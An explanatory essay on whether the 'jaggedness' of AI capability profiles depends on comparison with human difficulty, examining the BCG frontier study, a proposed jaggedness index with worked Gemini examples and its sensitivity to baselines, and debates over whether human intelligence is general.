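# Is AI Jaggedness Only Relative to What Humans Find Difficult?

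## What does it mean to call an AI system jagged?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is called jagged when its abilities are uneven across tasks. Writers mostly apply the word to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which do some things better than almost any person but fail at things a child could manage. Helen Toner gave a typical example in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on why the pattern may persist. Leading models of 2024 answered around half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that a three-year-old would be able to count the crossings within a year, and was sure that the child would still be unable to answer the science questions.

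Descriptions like this one rely on a comparison with people. It is not obvious whether the comparison reveals an unevenness that the models have anyway or creates it.

A few terms help. A task is a piece of work with some test of success. A system's capability profile is the list of its levels of performance across a chosen set of tasks or abilities. Difficulty is how hard a task is, and there are several ways to put a number on it, the most familiar being to see how many people fail. A baseline is the reference against which someone judges a profile even or uneven, usually the scores of people. Here is a small example with invented figures:

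| Task | People who succeed | System's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often two drawn lines cross | 99% | 50% |
| Add up a restaurant bill | 90% | 95% |
| Translate a page of Portuguese | 5% | 95% |
| Prove a graduate-level theorem | 1% | 70% |

The right-hand column is the system's capability profile, and the middle column is the baseline. The tasks get harder for people from top to bottom, and the system does worst on the task that people find easiest. A graph of the profile in this order rises and then falls. If the tasks are listed as crossings, theorem, bill, translation, the graph never falls, although the system has not changed.

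### Where the word came from

The word "jagged" came into AI research through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's model as of the end of April 2023), or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

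About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a niche market through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored the quality of their answers about 32% higher. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes showed that the obvious answer was wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting.

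These figures are out of date, since current models are far ahead of the GPT-4 of 2023, but the picture that accompanied them has lasted longer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues drew a frontier around the tasks on which AI helps, and a dashed line through tasks that seem about equally hard to human knowledge workers. The metaphor of jaggedness describes how the frontier crosses back and forth over the dashed line, so it already depends on human perception of difficulty.

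The experiment gives the metaphor limited support. The researchers pretested both sets of tasks and adjusted them until one lay inside the frontier and the other outside, so the results show that such pairs exist but not how common they are. The results also describe consultants working with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone. The researchers designed the two sets, with help from senior people at the firm, to be of comparable complexity, but they did not base that match on equal human success rates. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and, according to Harvard Business School (2026), in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026.

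Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the study, later recalled in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the term described work AI did very well or very badly in ways that "didn't map very well to our human intuition" of difficulty. The essay listed diagnosis and hard mathematics as strengths, and simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine as weaknesses.

*Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to a July 25, 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy used it to describe how the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems yet get some very simple questions wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that the word might have come from there.

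Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, in both cases "by human standards" (Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*). He added a contrast with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This contrast is a separate claim about how a mind's abilities are correlated, and one could check it for a language model without asking what people find easy.

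### A current example

Many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 have since disappeared, as Metz notes, but the contrasts remain. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that also finished without errors.

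Eleven days before the proof, Anthropic had announced a new version of its model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built the test from 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

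Fable 5.2's 41.3% is a steep rise from the 2.5% that the best agent managed in October 2025, but it still fell short on more than half of the projects. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

This pair of results looks uneven mostly because of what people had done beforehand. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, while professionals had already completed every project in the Index. Anyone who knows this would expect AI to complete the freelance projects before proving the hypothesis. Without this history, there is only a proved theorem and a success rate of 41.3%, and it is hard to say what is jagged about those two facts. A measure of difficulty that did not depend on people might still rank the theorem far above the projects, but somebody would have to supply that measure.

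The two cases also differ in ways that make them hard to compare. Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude for much of the way, whereas an agent in the Index works from the brief and the files. The proof is a single success, while the Index reports a rate over many attempts. A computer can check a proof line by line, but a person has to judge a design made for a client. The projects in the Index also span 23 categories of work, and presumably few of the professionals behind them could have done each other's jobs, so "easy for people" here means easy for the right specialist.

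In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky writes that one could earlier have asked whether the famous mathematical problems AI was solving were ones that turned out to be "easier for AI". He thinks this suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the warning sign. That seems a fair reply to a worry about selection, but the suspicion makes sense only if difficulty for mathematicians and difficulty for machines can differ, even within mathematics.

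### Three uses of the word

Researchers now call many things jagged. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists unevenness across tasks, as well as cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones, where accuracy falls as a model spends more steps on reasoning, and where performance collapses as problems grow more complex.

Those cases concern how a score changes as some other quantity grows. When writers describe unevenness across tasks, they mean at least three different things, which are easy to confuse.

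In the most common sense, an AI system is jagged if its successes don't follow the order of difficulty for humans. The consultants' frontier is jagged in this sense, and Karpathy's post uses the word the same way. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also calls models jagged because they reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that are simple for most people, and it proposes ways to measure this.

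To define jaggedness exactly, let *h(t)* be the share of people who succeed at a task *t*, and *s(t)* the system's success rate on it. The system follows the human order if *s(t)* is at least as high as *s(u)* whenever *h(t)* is higher than *h(u)*. It is jagged if some pair of tasks breaks this rule. In the invented table, counting crossings and proving the theorem break it, because 99% of people succeed at the first and 1% at the second, while the system scores 50% and 70%. The definition depends on *h*, so it has no meaning without a human comparison. One could compare the system with something else, such as a second AI model, but that would be a different claim about the system and might well have a different answer.

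Other writers use "jagged" to mean that a system's abilities differ greatly in level. Mollick's essay in One Useful Thing describes models that improved rapidly in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning but very little in memory. The simplest measure of such differences uses no human scores. It is the gap between the highest and lowest values of *s*, which is 45 percentage points in the table.

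It does assume that 50% at counting crossings and 95% at adding up a bill are levels on the same scale. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which charts human and AI scores on a range of benchmarks, warns that the scores are comparable only within each benchmark. The same applies to Anthropic's table, where Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of computer use and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. That 48-point gap may reflect a difference in how hard the tests are as much as any difference between the two abilities.

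Differences in level and departures from the human order can occur separately. A system that scored 68%, 69%, 70% and 71% down the table would break the human order at every step, though its scores would hardly differ. The people in the table have scores that run from 99% down to 1%, and they follow the human order perfectly because they define it. Hardly anyone would call them jagged for being better at sums than at theorems.

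"Jagged" also describes AI systems that perform differently on nearly identical tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from users' experience of getting a correct answer to one prompt and a confident mistake on a similar one, sometimes after a small change in phrasing or formatting. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days, and the altered version mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. The models did substantially worse on the altered problems.

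By the rules of arithmetic, small kiwis still count, so this kind of inconsistency can be identified without a human baseline. But human judgment is often still involved in deciding which prompts are similar. Prompts are "nearby-looking" only to someone who sees them that way, and Mitchell writes of rewordings that are equivalent to a human. Where logic or mathematics determines which changes matter, however, inconsistency is a promising candidate for unevenness by a system's own standard.

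The claim that Claude is jagged could mean several things, and whether the unevenness is a property of the system, of the comparison, or of both may depend on which is meant. It could mean that Claude fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard. Jaggedness in this sense is relative to people, just as a food can be nutritious for one species and useless to another. The claim could also mean that Claude's abilities differ in level, or that its answers flip between equivalent questions. Jaggedness in these senses may not depend on people, provided that we can define comparable levels and equivalent questions without referring to human judgment.

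## If human scores are the baseline, what does a jaggedness score measure?

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a jaggedness index that deliberately uses people as the baseline. They call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept" because people see an AI system as jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses are unlike their own. The index measures how much a system's lead over people, or its lag behind them, varies from task to task. It therefore depends on which people and tasks are included, and it can change a good deal while the system stays the same.

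Morris and colleagues chose a human baseline mainly because many worries about safety and usability concern the differences between what people and models can do. They compare models with groups because no single person is equally good at everything. If the baseline were one lawyer who plays the violin, a model would look weak at law and music largely because the lawyer is unusually good at both. Averaging over many people removes the effect of one person's strengths and weaknesses, although Morris and colleagues grant that groups are also better at some things than others.

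The human baseline could come from a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Data on average adults may be easier to find, but experts can be more informative when the stakes depend on professional skill, as in coding and cybersecurity.

### From scores to an index

For each task, the method needs the system's score *x*, the average human score *μ*, and the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. It then computes

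*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 2 means the system scored two standard deviations above the human average. If human scores are normally distributed, only about 2% of people score higher.

Some systems are so much better than people at certain tasks that one very large *z* would outweigh the others. Morris and colleagues therefore cap each value at a limit *C*, for example 3, so that anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. They concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a *z* of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1).

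The capped values together make up the system's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is their standard deviation:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ (*z′* − *m*)² ]

*N* is the number of tasks, *z′* is the capped value for each task, *m* is the mean of the capped values, and Σ is the sum over all tasks. *J* ranges from 0 to *C*. With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two capped values.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question contest for school students. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

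| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *z* is 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, so *J* is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the values are 2.29 and 0.47, and *J* is 0.91. Morris and colleagues read the fall in *J* as a sign that Gemini was becoming smoother, because it had improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

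They use these numbers only to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two tests. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the general release of a newer Google model than either of these on October 13, 2026, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

### Which humans?

The two human averages in the table come from very different groups of people. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the AIME, invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one earlier contest and at least the top 5% on another. The average of 6.24 therefore comes from students who had already outscored most entrants in an earlier mathematics contest.

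The average for the puzzles comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited nearly 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each person five puzzles, with three attempts per puzzle. They warn that the result reflects how a paid internet worker typically does at that rate of pay and is not a universal estimate of human ability.

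Morris and colleagues label the mathematics average as an expert one, but *J* combines a distance from top students with a distance from online workers as if both were measured from the same group of people.

Suppose ordinary adults sat the AIME instead. They would presumably do very badly, and guessing would hardly help because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If they averaged one correct answer out of 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 13.2 would reach the cap of 3 however widely the adults' scores varied. Its *J* would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 with no change in the model.

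Using experts for both tests would also make the samples match. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, explains that the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard's "Human Panel" score of 98% came from one person, who attempted 100 private puzzles. A single person's score has no standard deviation, but if a group of such solvers averaged 98% with a standard deviation of 7 points or less, both models would be at −3 on the puzzles.

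| People who take the AIME | People who solve the puzzles | *J* of Gemini 2.5 Pro | *J* of Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entrants | Online workers | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary adults (assumed scores) | Online workers | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Contest entrants | Expert solvers (assumed scores) | 2.49 | 2.64 |

If experts provide the baseline on both tests, Gemini 3 Pro is instead the more jagged model. It solved 75% of the puzzles, up from its predecessor's 41%, but the cap hides that improvement, while its small gain in mathematics still counts.

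Without the cap, the result for ordinary adults and online workers depends on how much the adults' AIME scores vary. If the standard deviation of those scores were below about 0.7 points, which is quite possible when most people score 0 or 1, Gemini 3 Pro would again come out more jagged. Its gain of 1.05 points in mathematics would outweigh its gain of 34 percentage points on the puzzles.

The worked example also uses the wrong standard deviation. The method needs the standard deviation across people, but LeGris and colleagues computed their 22.8% across the 400 puzzles, so it measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. They also report that 33.8% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Even if everyone else had scored the same, the standard deviation across people would be at least 33.4 points. With that minimum, *J* is 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.98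 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the drop between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36.

This correction is rough, since luck must account for part of the spread when each person sees only five puzzles, but it casts doubt on Morris and colleagues' reading of −1.02 as roughly the bottom 16% of human performance. A system that solves 41% of the puzzles does better than the 16.7% of people who solved none and those who solved one or two out of five.

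Changing the baseline doesn't always make a large difference. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a real case from a newer test, in which players have to work out the rules of small game-like environments without instructions. The test scores how efficiently a player completes each level compared with people. The foundation changed the reference from the second-best human player to the median one, and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%. Scores rose by only half a percentage point, for both people and AI systems. But that is the change in the overall score, and a profile can become more or less uneven while its average hardly moves.

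*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal co-written by Morris, would avoid mixing samples by giving every task to one representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The adults would get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. For each ability, the profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms.

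Percentages need no cap, but a system slightly better than everyone in the sample and one vastly better would both score 100%. The scores also depend on which people researchers choose to sample. Burnell and colleagues set a minimum level of schooling because they want to know how systems will do in real-world situations, which require abilities that people typically hone through formal education. If they had included adults with less schooling, AI systems would presumably have scored higher on the tasks that depend most on school.

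### What counts as smooth

*J* is 0 when a system scores the same number of standard deviations above, or below, the human average on every task. A system that matches the human average everywhere has a *J* of 0, however uneven those averages are. Morris and colleagues accept this and call such a system smooth. If people were bad at mental arithmetic and very good at recognizing faces, a machine with the same abilities would count as smooth, though another kind of mind might find both people and the machine uneven.

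A system can also be smooth while scoring well above the human average. One that scored 9.74 out of 15 on the AIME and 87% on the puzzles would be one standard deviation above the human average on both, so its *J* would be 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro could also have become smooth by doing worse on the AIME. Given its 41% on the puzzles, an AIME score of about 2.7 would have given it a *J* of 0.

A system that answered every question correctly on both tests would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57, and a *J* of 0.47. One that got every question wrong would have a *J* of 0.52. Neither system does better on one test than on the other. Their *J* values are above zero because the human averages lie at different distances from the top and bottom of the two scales.

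*J* also doesn't measure whether a system follows the human order of difficulty. A system that succeeded 100%, 99%, 98% and 97% of the time at the four invented tasks, from counting line crossings to proving the theorem, would follow the human order perfectly, and its scores would barely vary. But it would be only slightly above people on the first two tasks, and so far above them on the other two, which few people can do, that it would reach the cap. Its *J* would be 1.40, almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

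It is hard to judge whether a given *J* is large without knowing how individual people would score. Morris and colleagues give no such figures, but they can be roughly estimated. If people's scores on two tests were normally distributed and unrelated, about one person in five would have a *J* at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about one in thirty would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, these shares would fall to about one in fourteen and fewer than one in 300. Under these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's profile on the two tests would be unusual for a person but not unheard of.

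### Tasks that nobody can do

The formula doesn't work on tasks that no one can do. If everyone scores 0, the standard deviation is also 0, so computing *z* means dividing by zero. Morris and colleagues recognize the problem, and the cap is partly a remedy for it, since it turns an infinite *z* into 3. But a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts then gets the same value as one that always succeeds. For a system that fails every time, as people do, *z* is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

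Morris and colleagues also suggest replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's scores from the median score. This measure is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it has the same problem in more cases, because it is 0 whenever more than half of the people get the same score. That could easily happen if ordinary adults took the AIME, since most of them might score 0.

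Tasks that nearly everyone can do cause a similar problem. If people average 99.5% on a task with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a system that scores 98% gets a *z* of −3. A shortfall of 1.5 percentage points would then count as the deepest valley the cap allows.

Test designers can leave out tasks that people can't do. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested ARC-AGI-3 on 458 members of the public, it dropped or revised any environment that proved too difficult, and at least two people had beaten each one that remained. This makes sense for a test of whether AI can learn as people do. But a profile built only from such tests omits whatever a system can do that people can't, and those abilities could be among its highest peaks.

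### Which tasks?

Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list from which to build a profile. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, would be based on psychological theories that have about ten to twenty broad categories. Lists of practical skills, such as writing and coding, are much longer. O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, has 232 work activities, and ESCO, its European counterpart, has around 14,000 skills. Finally, a list of deployed impacts would be based on what people and businesses use AI for.

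These lists could easily give the same model different values of *J*. When the list consists of cognitive abilities, the measure depends on people for both the choice of abilities and the scores. Morris and colleagues warn that such a list may overlook important skills that are not human-like. Burnell and colleagues take their ten faculties from research on human cognition, but they think AI systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack. The profile would have no separate entry for those processes.

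Somebody has to cut any list of practical skills down to a manageable size, and there may be no fully principled way to do it. A list based on actual use has a different bias, because people presumably stop giving AI the tasks it does badly. Some of its weaknesses would then be missing from the list, and the system would look less jagged than it is across the work people would like it to do.

The number of entries for each ability also matters, because *J* gives every entry equal weight. If the list had nine mathematics tests with the same result as the AIME and one set of visual puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about as smooth as Gemini 3 Pro in the original example. Morris and colleagues point out that having too few categories can also mislead, because a peak and a dip within a broad category may cancel out.

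*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* notes that a benchmark average over a curated list counts each region of the task space once, while users encounter regions in proportion to their size. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the jaggedness users perceive. If the two differ markedly, users may be having trouble with prompts, or the benchmarks may not represent the tasks people bring to the model. Weighting each task by how often people need it would bring *J* closer to users' experience, but a programmer and a novelist would then get different values for the same model.

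## Would any two different minds look uneven to each other?

Morris and colleagues had practical reasons for using people as the baseline, but the comparison works just as well in reverse. If an AI system were the baseline, people would have the odd peaks and valleys. Karpathy made this point in December 2025, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, about a popular drawing that lays a human profile over an AI profile. He liked the drawing because it shows that human intelligence is "also jagged in its own different way".

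As an argument, the thought runs like this:

1. To call a mind jagged is to say that its lead over a baseline, or its lag behind it, varies from task to task.
2. If one mind's lead over another varies, the other's lead over the first varies by exactly the same amount.
3. People serve as the baseline only because people are doing the measuring.
4. So jaggedness is not something that AI systems have and people lack. Each is as uneven to the other.

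The opening premise fits one common use of "jagged". *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), for example, calls the jagged profile of AI "precisely a description of a non-human-like profile". But people also use the word for large differences in level within a single profile, and for answers that change between equivalent questions, and the argument doesn't apply to those uses.

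### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose two minds, H and M, take four tasks, and that a point means the same on every task.

| Task (scored 0–10) | H | M | M's lead over H | H's lead over M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | −6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 | −6 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.74 | 2.55 | 4.36 | 4.36 |

Swapping the baseline reverses every sign in the last two columns but leaves their standard deviation at 4.36. Swapping also doesn't change how often the two minds rank a pair of tasks in opposite orders, which happens in four of the six pairs, where the task that H does better is the one that M does worse.

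The claim that any two different minds would look uneven to each other is slightly too strong. A mind that scored 10, 7, 4 and 3 would beat H by one point on every task. Both minds would score much higher on some tasks than on others, but neither would look uneven to the other. The argument applies only to minds whose relative strengths differ.

The symmetry also requires a shared scale. Morris and colleagues' index doesn't provide one, because it divides each gap by how widely people's scores vary, and making AI systems the baseline changes that unit. Suppose H and M are the average scores of people and AI systems, and that scores on every task have a standard deviation of 2 points among people but only 1 point among AI systems. Without the cap, M's index against people is 2.18, and people's index against the AI systems is 4.36.

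Even with a shared scale, the argument doesn't prove that the two minds are equally uneven by every measure. In the bottom row of the table, M's own scores vary slightly less than H's. A mind that scored 5 on every task would be a clearer example. Its lead over H would have a standard deviation of 2.74, as would H's lead over it, even though its own scores wouldn't vary at all. The symmetry is in the differences between the two profiles, which don't determine the shape of either one.

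Which mind looks more uneven can also depend on how the tasks are scored. If the testers mark task D out of 20 and double everyone's score on it, H has 4 points on D and M has 8. The standard deviation of H's scores falls to 2.29 and M's falls to 2.35, so M is now the more uneven of the two, although neither mind has changed. They are still equally uneven relative to each other, now at 4.56.

Rescaling a task's scores can't change who does better on it, as long as the scores stay in order. If M raised its score on task A from 3 to 9, it would do at least as well as H on all four tasks under any such rescaling. But that is a fact about how capable M is, and we can infer little from it about how even M is. A mind could match H on three tasks, beat it on A, and have a less even profile as a result. We also can't rank two minds this way when each does better than the other on some tasks, as is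 still true of people and AI systems.

### Are people general?

One objection to the argument is that people are not an arbitrary baseline. If human intelligence were general and other kinds were not, it might be a natural standard of evenness, and departures from it would be real gaps. In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general.

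Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Sullivan, in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes him as calling human generality "simply an illusion". He said that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but that there are many problems they cannot imagine.

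This is a sound warning about evidence. A mind that never noticed the problems beyond its reach would feel general however narrow it was, so feeling general doesn't prove that it is. But the warning doesn't show that people are narrow, and it fits poorly with another of LeCun's examples. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that people "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the tree of possible moves. Yet people can imagine chess, since they invented it. Weaknesses that people can see, like this one, are better evidence of specialization than problems nobody can name.

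Those weaknesses vary in size. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, compares chess with multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations, and the processor in a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in one second than a person could in a lifetime. The gap in chess was much smaller. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by two wins to one, with three draws. Chess programs have since become far better than any person, but the essay points out that they still can't do a lifetime's work in a second. Compared with computers, then, people are also uneven, and they are much weaker at multiplication than at chess.

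Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He considers a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and today's large AI models approximations of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. He added that it was amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had produced chess, science and the Boeing 747.

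LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, according to a report on Webull, a trading platform. He granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning that it could run any program with unlimited time and memory. But he said that it is very inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

The claim about functions is correct, but it can't show whether a person, a language model or a pocket calculator is broadest, because by its standard all three cover practically nothing. A function here is a rule that gives an answer for every possible input. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and a rule with no pattern needs a separate answer for each. Storing those answers would take about 10³⁰ bits, more than any brain or data center could hold.

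Most of these functions are also unlike any problem that people care about. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner is told that the function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to predict what it does to 0. Most people would guess 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers. No learner can beat chance across all of them, so people's inability to do so is hardly a human limitation.

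Hassabis's distinction therefore answers the counting argument, since a mind can be general without being universal. But generality in Turing's sense is too easy to achieve, because even a 1980s home computer would have it with unlimited memory and time. It is also a yes-or-no property, so it can't make one profile more even than another. A machine that can carry out any procedure may still be unable to discover the right one from experience in a reasonable time.

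The remark about chess and airplanes is better evidence, because it shows that human abilities extend well beyond the tasks evolution selected them for. The examples have their own bias, since they can only include things people managed to invent. Still, Sullivan reports that many researchers disagree with LeCun, arguing that people don't have to be the best at everything to be generalists, especially compared with a calculator. That seems right, but nothing in the exchange suggests that human abilities are all at one level, so people could be an uneven baseline even if they were the most general minds in existence.

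### A goal without generality

In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors developed the case into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the usual view of human generality is circular, because people define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. He is good by human standards, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better, so they conclude that he "is not objectively good at chess".

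Comparing Carlsen with a program shows that human performance isn't the only possible standard, but it just replaces one baseline with another. Losing at chess also doesn't show that a mind is specialized, because a mind that did everything to the same mediocre standard would be completely general and would still lose to a specialist. To show that people are specialized, one has to show that they do much better at some things than at others. Goldfeder and colleagues come closer to this when they argue that evolution made people good at the skills they needed to survive, such as moving around, and left them poor at things like chess.

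They propose replacing artificial general intelligence with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and to adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They propose to measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, since a checklist of skills would never end. In their view, a good definition has to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and most definitions of general intelligence fail at least one of these tests. They reject OpenAI's definition, based on outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work", because anyone applying it would have to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks.

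Their own definition still relies on humans, whose performance sets the level a system has to exceed and whose abilities supply much of the list of tasks. Any other task counts only if it has utility, a term they leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, both of which presumably depend on what people want. Relying on people is reasonable in a goal for research, since people will use the systems, but it doesn't provide a neutral standard of evenness.

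Learning speed has the same problem as performance. A system might learn a new board game in minutes and take years to learn plumbing, so its profile of learning speeds could be as jagged as any other. The profile would also depend on how we measure speed. A system that needs millions of examples but gets through them in an hour learns quickly in terms of time but slowly in terms of examples.

Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive on why unevenness should be normal. Any system has limited resources, and those it uses for one task aren't available for another, so they doubt that an AI that folded both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. That gives a reason to expect every finite mind to be uneven, but it doesn't establish how uneven. They also grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

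### Strange minds and narrow minds

If every mind has its own strengths and weaknesses, it may be a mistake to rank minds on one scale. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments.

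To turn this into a single number, someone has to divide the possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each, and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these choices are always partly arbitrary, so while one set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible will always give a very different result.

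They don't think using humans as the standard solves the problem. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and nobody uses them as the standard. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any real quantity underlies performance on all tasks. If one did, it could settle how to weight the tasks. Success on IQ tests may correlate with a wider set of abilities, but at best only in humans. Language models can score above the human average on these tests without having those abilities.

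Which mind scores higher on the four invented tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. If all four count equally, M beats H by 6 points to 5. If task A counts for 70% and the others for 10% each, H wins by 7.4 to 4.2. But if M scored 9 on task A instead of 3, it would score at least as high as H under every weighting. So the argument rules out a complete ranking of minds, but some pairs may still have a clear order.

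Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This limits what the symmetry argument can show. Suppose task D is chess, and a chess program scores 10 on it and 0 on everything else. The program and H are equally uneven to each other, with a standard deviation of 6.42 in both directions. Yet H can do all four tasks to some degree, while the program can do only one. To make the program look broad, someone would have to count hundreds of chess positions as separate tasks, which would be hard to defend. The case is less clear for language models, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arguably much narrower than people, depending on how one divides up the tasks.

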